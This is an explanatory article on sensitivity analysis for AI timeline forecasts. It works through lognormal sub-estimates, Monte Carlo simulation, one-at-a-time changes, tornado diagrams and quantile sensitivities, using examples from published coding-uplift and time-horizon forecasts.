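# Sensitivity analysis in AI timeline forecasts: how a change in one sub-estimate moves the percentiles of the arrival date

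## How a timeline forecast is built from smaller estimates

An AI timeline forecast is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will first reach a stated level of ability, such as doing all the programming work of a leading AI company. The date when that happens is called the arrival date. Because it is uncertain, a careful forecast spreads its probability over many possible dates. Forecasters usually split the question into smaller ones, such as how far AI systems still have to go and how fast they are improving, then put a range on each answer and calculate the arrival dates that follow. These answers are the forecast's sub-estimates, which many authors call "parameters" or "inputs". Sensitivity analysis is the study of how much the forecast arrival date depends on each sub-estimate.

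The more parameters a model has, the more it needs sensitivity analysis. The AI Futures Model, a prominent recent one, has 33, according to *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a note from METR, a research group that measures AI abilities. METR's alternative has 8. Even with 8, nobody can tell just by looking at the model which parameters the forecast depends on most.

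*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), published alongside the rapid-progress scenario AI 2027, is a simpler example. It estimated when a leading company would have a superhuman coder, meaning an AI that does all the coding work of the company's best engineer, much faster and more cheaply. One of its two methods starts from the time horizon of AI systems, which is the length of task they can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. In March 2025 this was 15 minutes at 80% success. The forecasters then had to estimate what time horizon a superhuman coder would need and how long each doubling would take. Both put the doubling time at about 4.5 months, but Nikola Jurkovic's median estimate of the required horizon was a month and a half of working time, while Eli Lifland's was ten years.

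Going from a quarter-hour to a month and a half of work (about 250 hours, or 1,000 quarter-hours) takes about ten doublings, since ten doublings multiply a number by 1,024. At 4.5 months per doubling, that is 45 months. Reaching ten working years of 2,000 hours each, or 80,000 quarter-hours, takes a little over 16 doublings, or 73 months. The published model also allows the doublings to speed up or slow down, accounts for AI helping with its own development, and adjusts for cost, speed and the lead of in-house systems over public ones. With these included, both forecasters' medians under this method fell in 2027.

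The newer *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) has the same structure. It forecasts the arrival of the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a leading AI company's whole coding staff. To do this, it extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers. Daniel Kokotajlo's middle estimates are an uplift of 2 at the time of the post in August 2026, an uplift of 20 when the Automated Coder arrives, and five months for each doubling of "uplift minus 1". That quantity has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. His estimates therefore put the Automated Coder's arrival around May 2028.

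### Percentiles, and why the early ones matter

Because all these sub-estimates are uncertain, the result is a distribution of arrival dates, usually reported as percentiles. The 10th percentile is the date by which the forecast gives a 10% chance of arrival, and the median is the 50th percentile. The 80% interval runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile. Forecasters also give 80% intervals for sub-estimates. For example, an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months per doubling leaves a 10% chance that the doubling time is below 2.5 months and a 10% chance that it is above 9.

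The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives Lifland's overall December 2025 forecast for the arrival of the Automated Coder. The 10th percentile is mid-2027, the median is mid-2032 and the 90th percentile is 2085. The median is therefore five years after the 10th percentile and more than fifty years before the 90th. Forecasts like this are normally skewed towards later dates, because an arrival that has not yet happened cannot come earlier than today but can come very late.

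Lifland and Jurkovic also conditioned their probabilities on no large catastrophe, no slowdown by governments or companies, and no serious disruption of supply chains. The August 2026 update assumes that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, and acknowledges that this assumption was unclear before. A reader who thinks a deliberate slowdown is likely would expect later real-world dates than these forecasts give.

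The early percentiles describe how soon one may have to be ready. Someone who took Lifland's December 2025 forecast at face value and prepared for the median date would have accepted a one-in-ten chance of being at least five years late. The commentator thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, rejects any plan that depends on AI arriving after 2027, and any plan that fails if the crucial events come later. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), most people in that community think extreme risks are more likely to be a few years away than a few months away, but still worth taking seriously for next year. Outcomes in the outer few percent of a forecast do occur. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, report that even their most aggressive model-based forecast, made less than three months earlier, gave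 less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress 1.7 times by November 2026. They interpret METR's measurements at Anthropic as implying that speed-up.

### The lognormal distribution

The number of months per doubling cannot fall below zero, but it might be several times what anyone expected. Forecasters usually give such quantities a lognormal distribution, one whose logarithm is bell-shaped. Under this distribution, a value below half the median is as likely as a value above twice the median. The median is therefore the geometric mean of the ends of the 80% interval, or the square root of their product. Lifland's interval for the time horizon that a superhuman coder needs ran from one month to 1,200 years, which is 1 to 14,400 months. The square root of 14,400 is 120, which gives his median of ten years. The arithmetic midpoint of the same interval is about 600 years.

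Two numbers fix a lognormal distribution completely: its median and its log standard deviation, meaning the standard deviation of the natural logarithm. The middle 80% of a bell curve reaches 1.2816 standard deviations to either side of the centre, so anyone can recover the second number from a published interval:

log standard deviation = ln(upper end ÷ median) ÷ 1.2816

### The two-factor example

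The following example uses invented numbers chosen for easy hand calculation. Months to arrival equal the number of doublings needed times the months per doubling. Both factors are lognormal and independent, so knowing one doesn't help predict the other.

| | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Log standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doublings needed | 8 | 12 | 18 | 0.316 |
| Months per doubling | 2.5 | 5 | 10 | 0.541 |
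| Months to arrival | 27 | 60 | 134 | 0.627 |

The first two rows are the assumptions, and their last column follows from the formula:

- doublings needed: ln(18 ÷ 12) ÷ 1.2816 = 0.405 ÷ 1.2816 = 0.316
- months per doubling: ln(10 ÷ 5) ÷ 1.2816 = 0.693 ÷ 1.2816 = 0.541

Months to arrival, in the bottom row, are also lognormal, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and the sum of two independent bell-shaped quantities is also bell-shaped. Their median is 12 × 5 = 60. The variances (the squares of the standard deviations) of independent quantities add up, so the variance of the logarithm is 0.316² + 0.541² = 0.100 + 0.293 = 0.393, and its standard deviation is √0.393 = 0.627.

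The 10th and 90th percentiles lie 1.2816 of these standard deviations below and above the median on the log scale, a distance of 0.803. Since e^0.803 is 2.23, the 10th percentile is 60 ÷ 2.23, or about 27 months, and the 90th is 60 × 2.23, or about 134 months. Counted from January 2027, the forecast gives a 10% chance of arrival by spring 2029, a 50% chance by January 2032 and a 90% chance by early 2038.

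Multiplying the low ends of the two intervals gives 8 × 2.5 = 20 months, which is earlier than the 10th percentile of the forecast. The chance of arrival within 20 months is only about 4%, because both factors would have to come out low at once. Multiplying the high ends gives 180 months, which is near the 96th percentile rather than the 90th.

### Monte Carlo simulation

Few real models reduce to a product of lognormals. Lifland and Jurkovic gave some probability to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before (10% less in their model). If the first doubling takes five months, twelve doublings take about 36 months, instead of 60 at a constant doubling time. Lifland put 45% on this pattern, 45% on a constant doubling time and 10% on doublings that get slower, and no single lognormal curve describes that combination.

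Monte Carlo simulation avoids the problem by drawing every sub-estimate at random from its distribution, calculating an arrival date, and repeating this many times. In the two-factor example, one run might draw 9 doublings and 8 months per doubling, giving 72 months, and the next might draw 15 doublings and 3 months, giving 45. After 10,000 runs, the computer sorts the results from earliest to latest. The 1,000th is the estimate of the 10th percentile, and it will lie close to the 27 months that the formula gives. If the model allows several growth patterns, each run draws the pattern first and then the numbers. The draws can also be correlated, as in Lifland and Jurkovic's second method. They reasoned that if one technical obstacle proves hard, others probably will too.

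### Median output and output at median inputs

A quicker calculation sets every sub-estimate to its median and runs the model once. The result can differ from the median of the forecast's simulations, sometimes significantly, according to the AI Futures Project's January 2026 post *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The post reports the two separately. Its "median arrival date" is the time by which the milestone has a 50% chance of having arrived, while its "arrival date with median parameters" is the result of the single run.

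In the two-factor example, the median forecast and the forecast from median inputs agree at 60 months because everything is symmetric on the log scale. Adding estimates can be enough to make them differ. Suppose a project has two independent, consecutive stages, each equally likely to take 2, 6 or 18 months. The median of each stage is 6, so median inputs give 12 months. But the nine equally likely combinations add up to 4, 8, 8, 12, 20, 20, 24, 24 and 36 months, so the median total is 20. It is higher because a long stage adds 12 months to the 6-month median while a short stage saves only 4, and five of the nine combinations include at least one long stage.

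Lifland and Jurkovic's second method adds up seven gaps between AI that masters a research benchmark and a superhuman coder, each measured in months of progress at the 2024 pace. Lifland's medians for the seven gaps add up to 42.5 months. The median of the simulated total will generally be higher, but the correlation between the gaps reduces the difference. If the gaps always rose and fell together, the median of the total would equal the sum of the medians.

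Another difficulty is that a choice between growth patterns has no median. When the AI Futures Project later ran the time-horizon model at median parameters, it had to give two dates for the superhuman coder, January 2027 with superexponential growth and September 2028 with exponential growth. These difficulties matter more in some models than in others. One simple extrapolation by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues in November 2026 gives July or September 2027 depending on whether it accounts for parameter uncertainty, a difference of only two months.

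The January 2026 post responded to newspapers that had mixed up such figures. Several had compared the project's old most likely year with its new model's output at median parameters. In the two-factor example, the mode, or most likely arrival time, is about 41 months away, while the median is 60 months and the mean is 73. A reporter who compared last year's mode with this year's median would report a 19-month delay even though the forecast had not changed.

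### Three questions that share the name "sensitivity"

To test how much an estimate affects the forecast, the analyst changes its value, recalculates, and compares the results. Lifland and Jurkovic did this with their estimate of the highest possible score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Changing that ceiling by 0.25 moved the date at which AI systems master the benchmark by around half a year. METR found a much larger effect in the AI Futures Model, where a single parameter could move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The result depends on how large a change the analyst tries, and it does not indicate whether such a change is plausible.

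How much of the overall uncertainty comes from an estimate depends partly on how unsure the forecaster is of it. In the two-factor example, a 10% cut in either factor brings every arrival time forward by 10%. But the forecaster is much less sure of the months per doubling, which has a log standard deviation of 0.541 against 0.316 for the other factor, so most of the spread in arrival times comes from the months per doubling.

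How far the forecast would move if we learned the true value of a sub-estimate depends on what that value is, so an estimate of the movement has to weight each possible value by its probability. If research established that a doubling takes exactly 5 months, the median in the two-factor example would stay at 60 months and the 80% interval would shrink from 27–134 months to 40–90. If the true value were 10 months, the median would rise to 120.

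Learning the true value of one factor can widen the interval. If that value were 13 months per doubling, the interval would run from 104 to 234 months, a width of 130 months compared with 107 in the original forecast. Any value above about 10.7 months would widen the interval, which has an 8% chance in the example. The AI Futures Project made a similar point when a reader asked whether the data from 2026 should reduce uncertainty about the Automated Coder. It replied that the data should do so on average, but that uncertainty could easily rise, particularly if the milestone came to look further off, because the probability would then spread over more years. Measured as a ratio, however, the interval in the two-factor example narrows whatever the true value is, with its upper end falling from about 5 times its lower end to 2.25 times.

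## Changing one estimate while holding the others fixed

One-at-a-time analysis is the simplest way to find out what a forecast depends on. The analyst sets every sub-estimate to a central value, usually its median, and calculates a baseline arrival date. The analyst then changes one sub-estimate, notes how far the date moves, and restores the original value before changing another. METR's 2028-to-2049 result for the Automated Coder comes from this kind of analysis.

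Kokotajlo's uplift forecast is convenient to practise on, because it has only three sub-estimates:

months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂[(uplift at the milestone − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1)]

The logarithm counts doublings, so log₂ of 8 is 3 because three doublings multiply a number by 8. An uplift of 1 means engineers work no faster with AI than without it, so "uplift minus 1" is the part that AI adds. The formula assumes this part doubles at a steady rate. Each row below the baseline changes one of Kokotajlo's medians and keeps the other two.

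| | Doublings | Months from August 2026 | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: 5 months, 20x at the milestone, 2x now | 4.25 | 21.2 | May 2028 |
| Doubling time 3.5 months | 4.25 | 14.9 | November 2027 |
| Uplift at the milestone 32x | 4.95 | 24.8 | September 2028 |
| Present uplift 4x | 2.66 | 13.3 | September 2027 |
| Present uplift 1.04x | 8.89 | 44.5 | Spring 2030 |

Cutting the doubling time by 30% cuts the wait by 30%, because the wait is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings. The two uplifts change only the number of doublings. Raising the milestone uplift from 20x to 32x, a 60% increase, adds only 0.7 of a doubling, or three and a half months. Raising it to 39x doubles "uplift minus 1" from 19 to 38, which adds one doubling, or five months.

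Present uplift follows the same rule in reverse, so each halving of "uplift minus 1" delays arrival by five months. The arrival date is therefore most sensitive to uplift when uplift is close to 1. A fall from 2x to 1.04x divides "uplift minus 1" by 25 and adds 23 months. At an uplift of exactly 1, the formula gives no arrival date because there is nothing to double.

### The evidence behind the three values

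Kokotajlo treated 1.04x as something like a lower bound on present uplift. The number comes from METR's (2026) experiment on open-source developers. With AI, newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less time on their tasks, and developers who had also taken part in an earlier study took 18% less. Speed is the inverse of time, so these are uplifts of 1 ÷ 0.96 = 1.04 and 1 ÷ 0.82 = 1.22. The confidence intervals run from 15% less time to 9% more for the new recruits and from 38% less to 9% more for the returning developers, so both include no speedup. METR thought the true effect could be much larger, because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The developers also used late-2025 AI, so the results are a poor guide to what engineers at a leading company could do in August 2026.

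A much higher figure comes from an April 2026 survey at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Staff estimated how much more productive the model Mythos Preview made them, and the geometric mean of their answers was 4x. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions what this means. On one straightforward reading, Anthropic would be just as happy if its technical staff had no AI but worked four times as fast. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, privately gave Kokotajlo's team a figure of 1.7x for AI research and development as a whole. The figure for coding alone is presumably higher.

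METR's Thomas Kwa tried to infer uplift from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that if a line of code is still as valuable as it was, coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output under every economic model he considered. Others at METR disagree. Kokotajlo's 2x for coding is therefore a compromise between sources that measure different things, and it is cautious if either Greenblatt or Kwa is roughly right.

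His doubling time also starts from Anthropic's surveys. In September 2025, heavy users of the company's coding tool put the uplift from an earlier model, Sonnet 4.5, at a median of 1.25x. In the seven months between that survey and the 4x result, "uplift minus 1" grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3. That is about 3.6 doublings, or a doubling time of about two months. The AI Futures Project considered this too fast, because Mythos Preview was ahead of the long-term trend in Anthropic's models. If Mythos Preview is dated to when that trend would have reached the same level, the growth takes about a year and the doubling time is 3.5 months. Kokotajlo settled on five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who both thought the true figure was longer.

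Employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them. The AI Futures Project says this doesn't affect the doubling time unless the bias has been growing. That is true if staff always report three times the true "uplift minus 1", because the factor of three cancels out, but other constant biases don't cancel. If staff overstate the uplift itself by 20% each time, for example, the true values would be about 1.04x and 3.3x. "Uplift minus 1" would then have grown 56-fold rather than twelvefold, and the doubling time would be even shorter than the surveys imply. Exaggeration also makes the estimate of present uplift too high, whether or not it changes the doubling time.

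The choice of average also matters, because the September figure is a median and the April figure is a geometric mean. According to Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Anthropic's researchers reported a median uplift of 2x and a mean of 2.5x for an intermediate model in February 2026. Switching from the median to the mean in that survey raises "uplift minus 1" from 1 to 1.5, which is nearly 0.6 of a doubling. At Kokotajlo's five months per doubling, that increase would take about three months.

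METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that its staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, citing the sample size, the framing of the questions and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers. METR's own survey of AI use (2026) points to slower growth. Respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. "Uplift minus 1" therefore rose from 0.3 to 1 in twelve months, a doubling time of about seven months. They expected only 2.5x by March 2027, which would mean a doubling time of 20 months. However, METR expects value to rise less than speed, so these answers do not measure exactly what Kokotajlo's formula uses.

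The 20x estimate for the milestone has the least data behind it. The full AI Futures Model gives 32x in the median case. Kokotajlo and his co-authors expect the true figure to be a little lower, because the full model does not account for AIs being less efficient than humans at coding tasks. A reader of the August post objected to the formula for using a threshold at all, so changing the 20x would not answer the objection. The reader argued that coding uplift measures how much faster human engineers work with AI, whereas the Automated Coder has to work without them. If the AI produces nothing on its own, a company will keep its programmers however high the uplift is. The reader suggested that evidence of AI working independently should count for much more.

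Anthropic's staff gave a far higher figure in October 2026. Those using its most capable internal model said they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, about double what staff had reported a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* If the present uplift is 12x, less than one doubling remains and the Automated Coder arrives in four months, around February 2027. METR collected these answers through informal polls and interviews. It considered the polls very weak evidence because, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, staff answered with little effort and a faster individual does not make the whole company faster by the same factor. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence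 that METR had found most informative, so outsiders have little to check the wider findings against.

### Slope, elasticity and swing

The slope is the change in the output per unit of change in a sub-estimate, measured for small changes. In the uplift model, an extra month of doubling time adds 4.25 months to the wait, because the wait contains 4.25 doublings. Near the baseline, an extra point of milestone uplift (21x instead of 20x) adds 0.38 months, and present uplift has a slope of −7.2 months per point. These slopes are hard to compare because doubling time is measured in months and uplift in points.

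Elasticity avoids the units by using percentages. It is the percentage change in the output divided by the percentage change in the sub-estimate:

- doubling time: 1
- present uplift: −0.68
- uplift at the milestone: 0.36

Increasing the doubling time by 10%, from 5 to 5.5 months, lengthens the wait by 10%. Increasing the milestone uplift by 10%, to 22x, lengthens it by 3.4%, and increasing the present uplift by 10%, to 2.2x, shortens it by 6.2%. The last two changes are slightly smaller than the elasticities imply because the formula is nonlinear in both uplifts, and a 10% increase is large enough for that to matter.

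Elasticities can still mislead because they depend on how an estimate is expressed. The elasticity for present uplift is almost twice as large as the one for uplift at the milestone, but both would be 0.34 in size if forecasters had been asked for "uplift minus 1", even though the forecast would be exactly the same. The whole difference arises because adding 10% to a present uplift of 2 increases "uplift minus 1" by 20%, while adding 10% to a milestone uplift of 20 increases it by only 10.5%.

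The swing is the distance the output moves when one sub-estimate crosses its whole plausible range and the others stay at baseline. Unlike slope and elasticity, it depends on how uncertain the sub-estimate is. The ranges in this table are illustrative. Those for present uplift and doubling time span much of the evidence above, while the range for the milestone is invented.

| Sub-estimate | Range | Months to arrival | Swing in months |
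|---|---|---|---|
| Present uplift | 1.2x to 4x | 32.8 to 13.3 | 19.5 |
| Doubling time | 3.5 to 7 months | 14.9 to 29.7 | 14.9 |
| Uplift at the milestone | 10x to 40x | 15.8 to 26.4 | 10.6 |

(The swings come from unrounded figures.)

A tornado diagram draws each swing as a horizontal bar, with a vertical line through all the bars at the baseline. The bars are ordered from widest at the top to narrowest at the bottom, which gives the diagram its name. A bar can extend further on one side of the baseline than on the other. Here the top bar would extend 11.6 months to the late side and 7.9 months to the early side.

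Present uplift ranks first here, although the doubling time has the larger elasticity, because the evidence on present uplift is much more scattered. A sub-estimate with a wide range can have a larger swing than one with a much steeper slope. A one-month change in the doubling time has about 11 times the effect of a one-point change in the milestone uplift. But if better data narrowed the doubling time to between 4.5 and 5.5 months, its swing would be only 4.2 months, less than half that of the milestone uplift, whose range covers 30 points.

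A tornado diagram is useful only if its ranges are well chosen. Extending the bottom of the range for present uplift from 1.2x to 1.04x, Kokotajlo's lower bound, would increase the swing from 19.5 to 31 months. Analysts should therefore use the same kind of range for every bar, such as the 80% interval. If one bar covers all conceivable values and another covers only the likely ones, their order mostly reflects that difference in ranges.

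### Interactions and the choice of baseline

In the two-factor example, 12 doublings at 5 months each take 60 months. Cutting either factor by 20% saves 12 months. Cutting both reduces the wait to 9.6 × 4 = 38.4 months, which saves 21.6 months (36%) rather than 24 (40%), because the second cut applies to a total that the first has already reduced. Raising both factors by 20% lengthens the wait by 44%. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one sub-estimate depends on the value of another.

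The discrepancy between separate and joint changes is larger in the uplift model. A doubling time of seven months adds 8.5 months to the baseline and a present uplift of 1.2x adds 11.6, for a sum of 20.1 months, but changing both at once adds 24.8. Arrival takes 53 months with all three sub-estimates at the slow ends of their ranges, and five and a half months with all three at the fast ends. The longest bar in the tornado diagram runs only from 13 to 33 months, so someone who read its ends as the earliest and latest plausible arrivals would put the earliest much too late and the latest much too early.

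The results of changing one estimate at a time also depend on the baseline. The slope is −36 months per point at a present uplift of 1.2x, −7.2 at 2x, and −2.4 at 4x. Two analysts using the same formula could therefore disagree about whether present uplift is worth measuring better, only because one started from METR's experiment and the other from Anthropic's survey.

Switching between growth patterns has a bigger effect. At a constant five months per doubling, going from 12 to 18 doublings adds 30 months. With Lifland and Jurkovic's superexponential growth and a first doubling of five months, the same six extra doublings add less than seven months. The number of doublings needed therefore matters much more with an exponential baseline than with a superexponential one, which an analyst who tried only one baseline would not discover.

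Changing the numbers in a formula cannot reveal a mistake in the formula itself. Kokotajlo's three-parameter version keeps the doubling time constant, whereas the full model shortens it as AI approaches the milestone and lets AI speed up its own development. According to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo's median after all considerations was November 2027, six months earlier than the simple formula gives.

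### How much of the space goes unexplored

Saltelli and Annoni's *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010) makes the best-known criticism of the method, a geometric one. If each sub-estimate is rescaled to run from −1 to 1, with the baseline at 0, the possible combinations of two sub-estimates fill a square, and those of three fill a cube. A run that changes only one sub-estimate stays within 1 of the centre, and so within the circle or sphere that just touches the sides. It therefore never reaches the corners, where several sub-estimates take extreme values at once.

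The circle covers 79% of the square and the sphere covers 52% of the cube. For an even number k of sub-estimates, the share is

π^(k/2) ÷ [2^k × (k/2)!]

With ten sub-estimates, the sphere containing all the one-at-a-time runs fills 306 ÷ 122,880, or 0.25%, of the cube of possible combinations. Andrea Saltelli's *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (UABDivulga, 2016) gives the 99.75% left outside, and also estimates that 96 out of 100 sensitivity analyses published in 2014 failed to vary their inputs together. The sphere's share is 1.6% for the eight parameters of METR's timeline model and about one part in five quadrillion for the 33 parameters of the AI Futures Model. Even these figures overstate the method's coverage, because its runs all lie on a few lines through the centre and leave the rest of the sphere empty.

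The region explored by changing one sub-estimate at a time is still small when measured by probability instead of volume, even though forecasters consider middle values likelier than extreme ones. Suppose ten independent sub-estimates are all lognormal, and the analyst moves each in turn to the ends of its 80% interval, 1.28 standard deviations from the median on the log scale. In a Monte Carlo simulation of the same forecast, only about 0.16% of runs would land within that distance of the centre, because the ten sub-estimates are very unlikely to all come out near their medians at once.

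A better defence of changing one estimate at a time is that the untested combinations do no harm if the model behaves predictably there. When the output is a sum of separate effects, one-at-a-time changes give the right answer for every combination. Saltelli accepts this for linear models, but gives a counterexample of a chemical reaction that becomes explosive only for a particular combination of inputs, which an analyst would never see by changing each input alone. A timeline model in which AI speeds up its own development could behave similarly if a moderately higher uplift and moderately faster feedback each made little difference alone but a large difference together.

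European Commission guidance from 2009 recommends using sensitivity analysis to explore how key parameters interact (quoted in JRC, 2010). Variance-based measures do this by varying all the sub-estimates at the same time.

### Where one-at-a-time analysis works well

The uplift formula is simple enough that one-at-a-time results can be combined exactly. A doubling time of 3.5 months multiplies the baseline wait by 0.70, and a present uplift of 4x multiplies it by 0.63. Together they multiply it by 0.44, giving 9.3 months, the same result as changing both inputs in the formula. For the two uplifts, the changes in months add. A milestone uplift of 32x adds 3.5 months and a present uplift of 4x subtracts 7.9, so together they shorten the wait by 4.4 months. Someone who knows how a formula combines its inputs can avoid most interaction errors without running a simulation.

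Often the question is about a single estimate. Kokotajlo deferred to colleagues and used five months per doubling where the corrected survey trend gave 3.5, which delays his arrival date in this model by 6.4 months. Varying the milestone uplift at the same time would obscure that effect. Similarly, if two forecasters disagree only about the present uplift, changing it alone shows how far their disagreement moves the date. Single changes also help catch coding mistakes. If a higher present uplift delays the Automated Coder, the programmer can start by checking how the code uses that estimate.

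The method is less suitable when the evidence for one sub-estimate also affects another. Someone who stops trusting Anthropic's surveys has reason to revise both the present uplift and the doubling time, so changing only one would represent a position that few people hold.

For larger models, analysts can repeat this from many random baselines, still changing one sub-estimate at a time. If a sub-estimate's effect is about the same across baselines, the result from a single baseline was probably safe to use. In the uplift model, the effect depends on the baseline. Cutting the doubling time from 5 to 3.5 months brings the arrival date forward by 4 months when the present uplift is 4x, and by 13 months when it is 1.04x.

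## How one change moves the early, middle and late percentiles

A change in one estimate usually moves the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of a forecast by different amounts. Changing one estimate while holding the others at their medians doesn't show this, because it shows only how far a single calculated date moves. In the two-factor example, cutting the median months per doubling by 20% makes the 10th percentile 5 months earlier, the median 12 months earlier and the 90th percentile 27 months earlier. Lowering only the bottom of the range for months per doubling makes them 5, 6 and 2 months earlier, respectively. An estimate can therefore matter a lot to someone preparing for early arrival but very little to someone asking how late it could be.

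### The runs that land on a percentile

A result from the mathematics of simulation explains these differences. If an analyst changes one sub-estimate slightly, the arrival date in each Monte Carlo run moves, in some runs more than in others. A percentile moves by the average movement of the runs that land on it. Hong (2009), in *Estimating Quantile Sensitivities*, proved this for a broad class of simulation models. "Quantile" is another word for percentile, so the result is known here as the quantile-sensitivity identity:

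dq/dθ = E[ dT/dθ | T = q ]

Here θ is the number the analyst changes, T is the arrival time in a run and q is the percentile. E is an average, and the part after the vertical bar restricts it to runs that arrive exactly at q.

A small change moves a percentile by the average movement of the runs near it. In 10,000 runs of the two-factor example, 1,000 arrive before the 10th percentile, at about 27 months, and around that point about 104 runs arrive per month. If a change makes half of the nearby runs arrive 0.2 months earlier and doesn't affect the other half, the average movement is 0.1 months. The half that moves contains 52 runs per month, so about 10 runs (52 × 0.2) that used to arrive just after the 27-month mark now arrive before it. That makes 1,010 runs before the mark, so the 10th percentile has to move earlier until only 1,000 runs come before it. At 104 runs per month, it moves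 about 0.1 months, which matches the average movement of the nearby runs.

Runs that arrive after 60 months do not affect this, because a small change cannot move them across the 27-month mark. The number of runs per month also cancels out, because when it is higher, more runs cross the mark but the mark moves less to compensate for each one.

Hong's proof takes the same two steps. Hong first calculates how quickly the probability of arrival by a fixed date changes, then how far the percentile must move to restore the original probability. Jiang and Fu (2015), in *On Estimating Quantile Sensitivities via Infinitesimal Perturbation Analysis*, give a more direct derivation.

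The identity requires arrival times to respond smoothly to the change. A timeline model violates this condition if a tiny change in an input can switch a run from exponential to superexponential growth, bringing its arrival forward by years. *Differential Quantile-Based Sensitivity in Discontinuous Models* (2023) covers models with such jumps. The identity is also exact only for small changes, because a large change alters which runs fall at the percentile. For the 20% changes below, it gives the right pattern but can be off by a few tenths of a month.

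### Products: lowering a median and lowering a low end

To apply the identity to the two-factor example, we need to know the factor values in the runs at each percentile. This table gives the median of each factor among the runs at each percentile.

| | Runs at the 10th percentile | Runs at the median | Runs at the 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months to arrival | 26.9 | 60 | 133.9 |
| Doublings needed | 9.8 | 12 | 14.7 |
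| Months per doubling | 2.7 | 5 | 9.1 |

The 10th percentile lies 0.803 below the median on the log scale, and the two factors share that distance in proportion to their variances. Months per doubling has 0.293 of the total variance of 0.393, or 75%, so it accounts for 0.598 of the distance. Its typical value in runs at the 10th percentile is therefore 5 ÷ e^0.598 = 2.7 months. The number of doublings accounts for the remaining 0.205, and its typical value in those runs is 12 ÷ e^0.205 = 9.8. Early arrivals in this forecast come mainly from faster doublings and partly from needing fewer of them.

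Cutting the median months per doubling from 5 to 4, without changing the log standard deviation, shortens the time to arrival by 20% in every run, and therefore at every percentile. The late percentiles move by the most months only because they start further away.

Lowering only the low end of the interval, from 2.5 to 2, takes a little more arithmetic because it changes both the median and the spread:

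- median months per doubling: √(2 × 10) = 4.47
- log standard deviation: ln(10 ÷ 4.47) ÷ 1.2816 = 0.628
- log standard deviation of months to arrival: √(0.100 + 0.394) = 0.703
- median arrival: 12 × 4.47 = 53.7 months
- distance to the 10th and 90th percentiles: a factor of e^(1.2816 × 0.703) = 2.46
- 10th percentile: 53.7 ÷ 2.46 = 21.8 months
- 90th percentile: 53.7 × 2.46 = 132.1 months

Cutting the low end of the doublings needed by the same 20%, from 8 to 6.4, gives a median of √(6.4 × 18) = 10.7 doublings and a log standard deviation of 0.403. The log standard deviation of months to arrival becomes √(0.163 + 0.293) = 0.675, and the three percentiles become 22.6, 53.7 and 127.4 months. The next table compares these changes and adds a 20% cut to the high end of months per doubling.

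| Change | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median months per doubling, 5 to 4 | −5.4 | −12.0 | −26.8 |
| Low end of months per doubling, 2.5 to 2 | −5.1 | −6.3 | −1.8 |
| Low end of doublings needed, 8 to 6.4 | −4.3 | −6.3 | −6.5 |
| High end of months per doubling, 10 to 8 | −0.5 | −6.3 | −24.9 |

Lowering only the low end of the months-per-doubling distribution moves the 10th percentile almost as much as lowering the whole distribution. Evidence that rules out very slow doublings barely affects the 10th percentile but makes the 90th two years earlier.

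The identity explains the pattern. Setting the low end to 2 lowers the 10th percentile of months per doubling by 20% and the median by 11%, but leaves the 90th percentile unchanged. Runs at the forecast's 10th percentile typically have 2.7 months per doubling, which is near the 13th percentile of that factor. Values there fall by 19%, and 19% of 26.9 months is about 5 months. Runs at the forecast's 90th percentile typically have 9.1 months per doubling, near the factor's 87th percentile, where values fall by 1.5%, or about 2 months.

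Changing the estimate of doublings needed shifts the forecast's percentiles more evenly, because runs at the outer percentiles have less extreme values of that factor. A typical run at the forecast's 90th percentile needs 14.7 doublings, which is only the 74th percentile for doublings. Lowering the low end of the doublings estimate to 6.4 still cuts the doublings in such a run by about 5%, so the forecast's 90th percentile moves by more than six months.

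For small changes there is a shortcut that works with any number of independent lognormal factors. Let r be the factor's log standard deviation divided by that of the whole forecast. If the low end of the factor's interval falls by x percent while the high end stays put, then

- the 10th percentile falls by about ½ × (1 + r) × x percent
- the median falls by about ½ × x percent
- the 90th percentile falls by about ½ × (1 − r) × x percent

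In the two-factor example, r is 0.86 for months per doubling and 0.50 for doublings needed. If a forecast depended on a single factor, r would be 1, so the 10th percentile would fall by x percent and the 90th would not move. In a product of ten equally uncertain factors, r is 0.32 for each, and the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles fall by 0.66x, 0.5x and 0.34x percent. Which end of an interval the forecaster moves therefore matters less when the uncertainty is spread across more factors.

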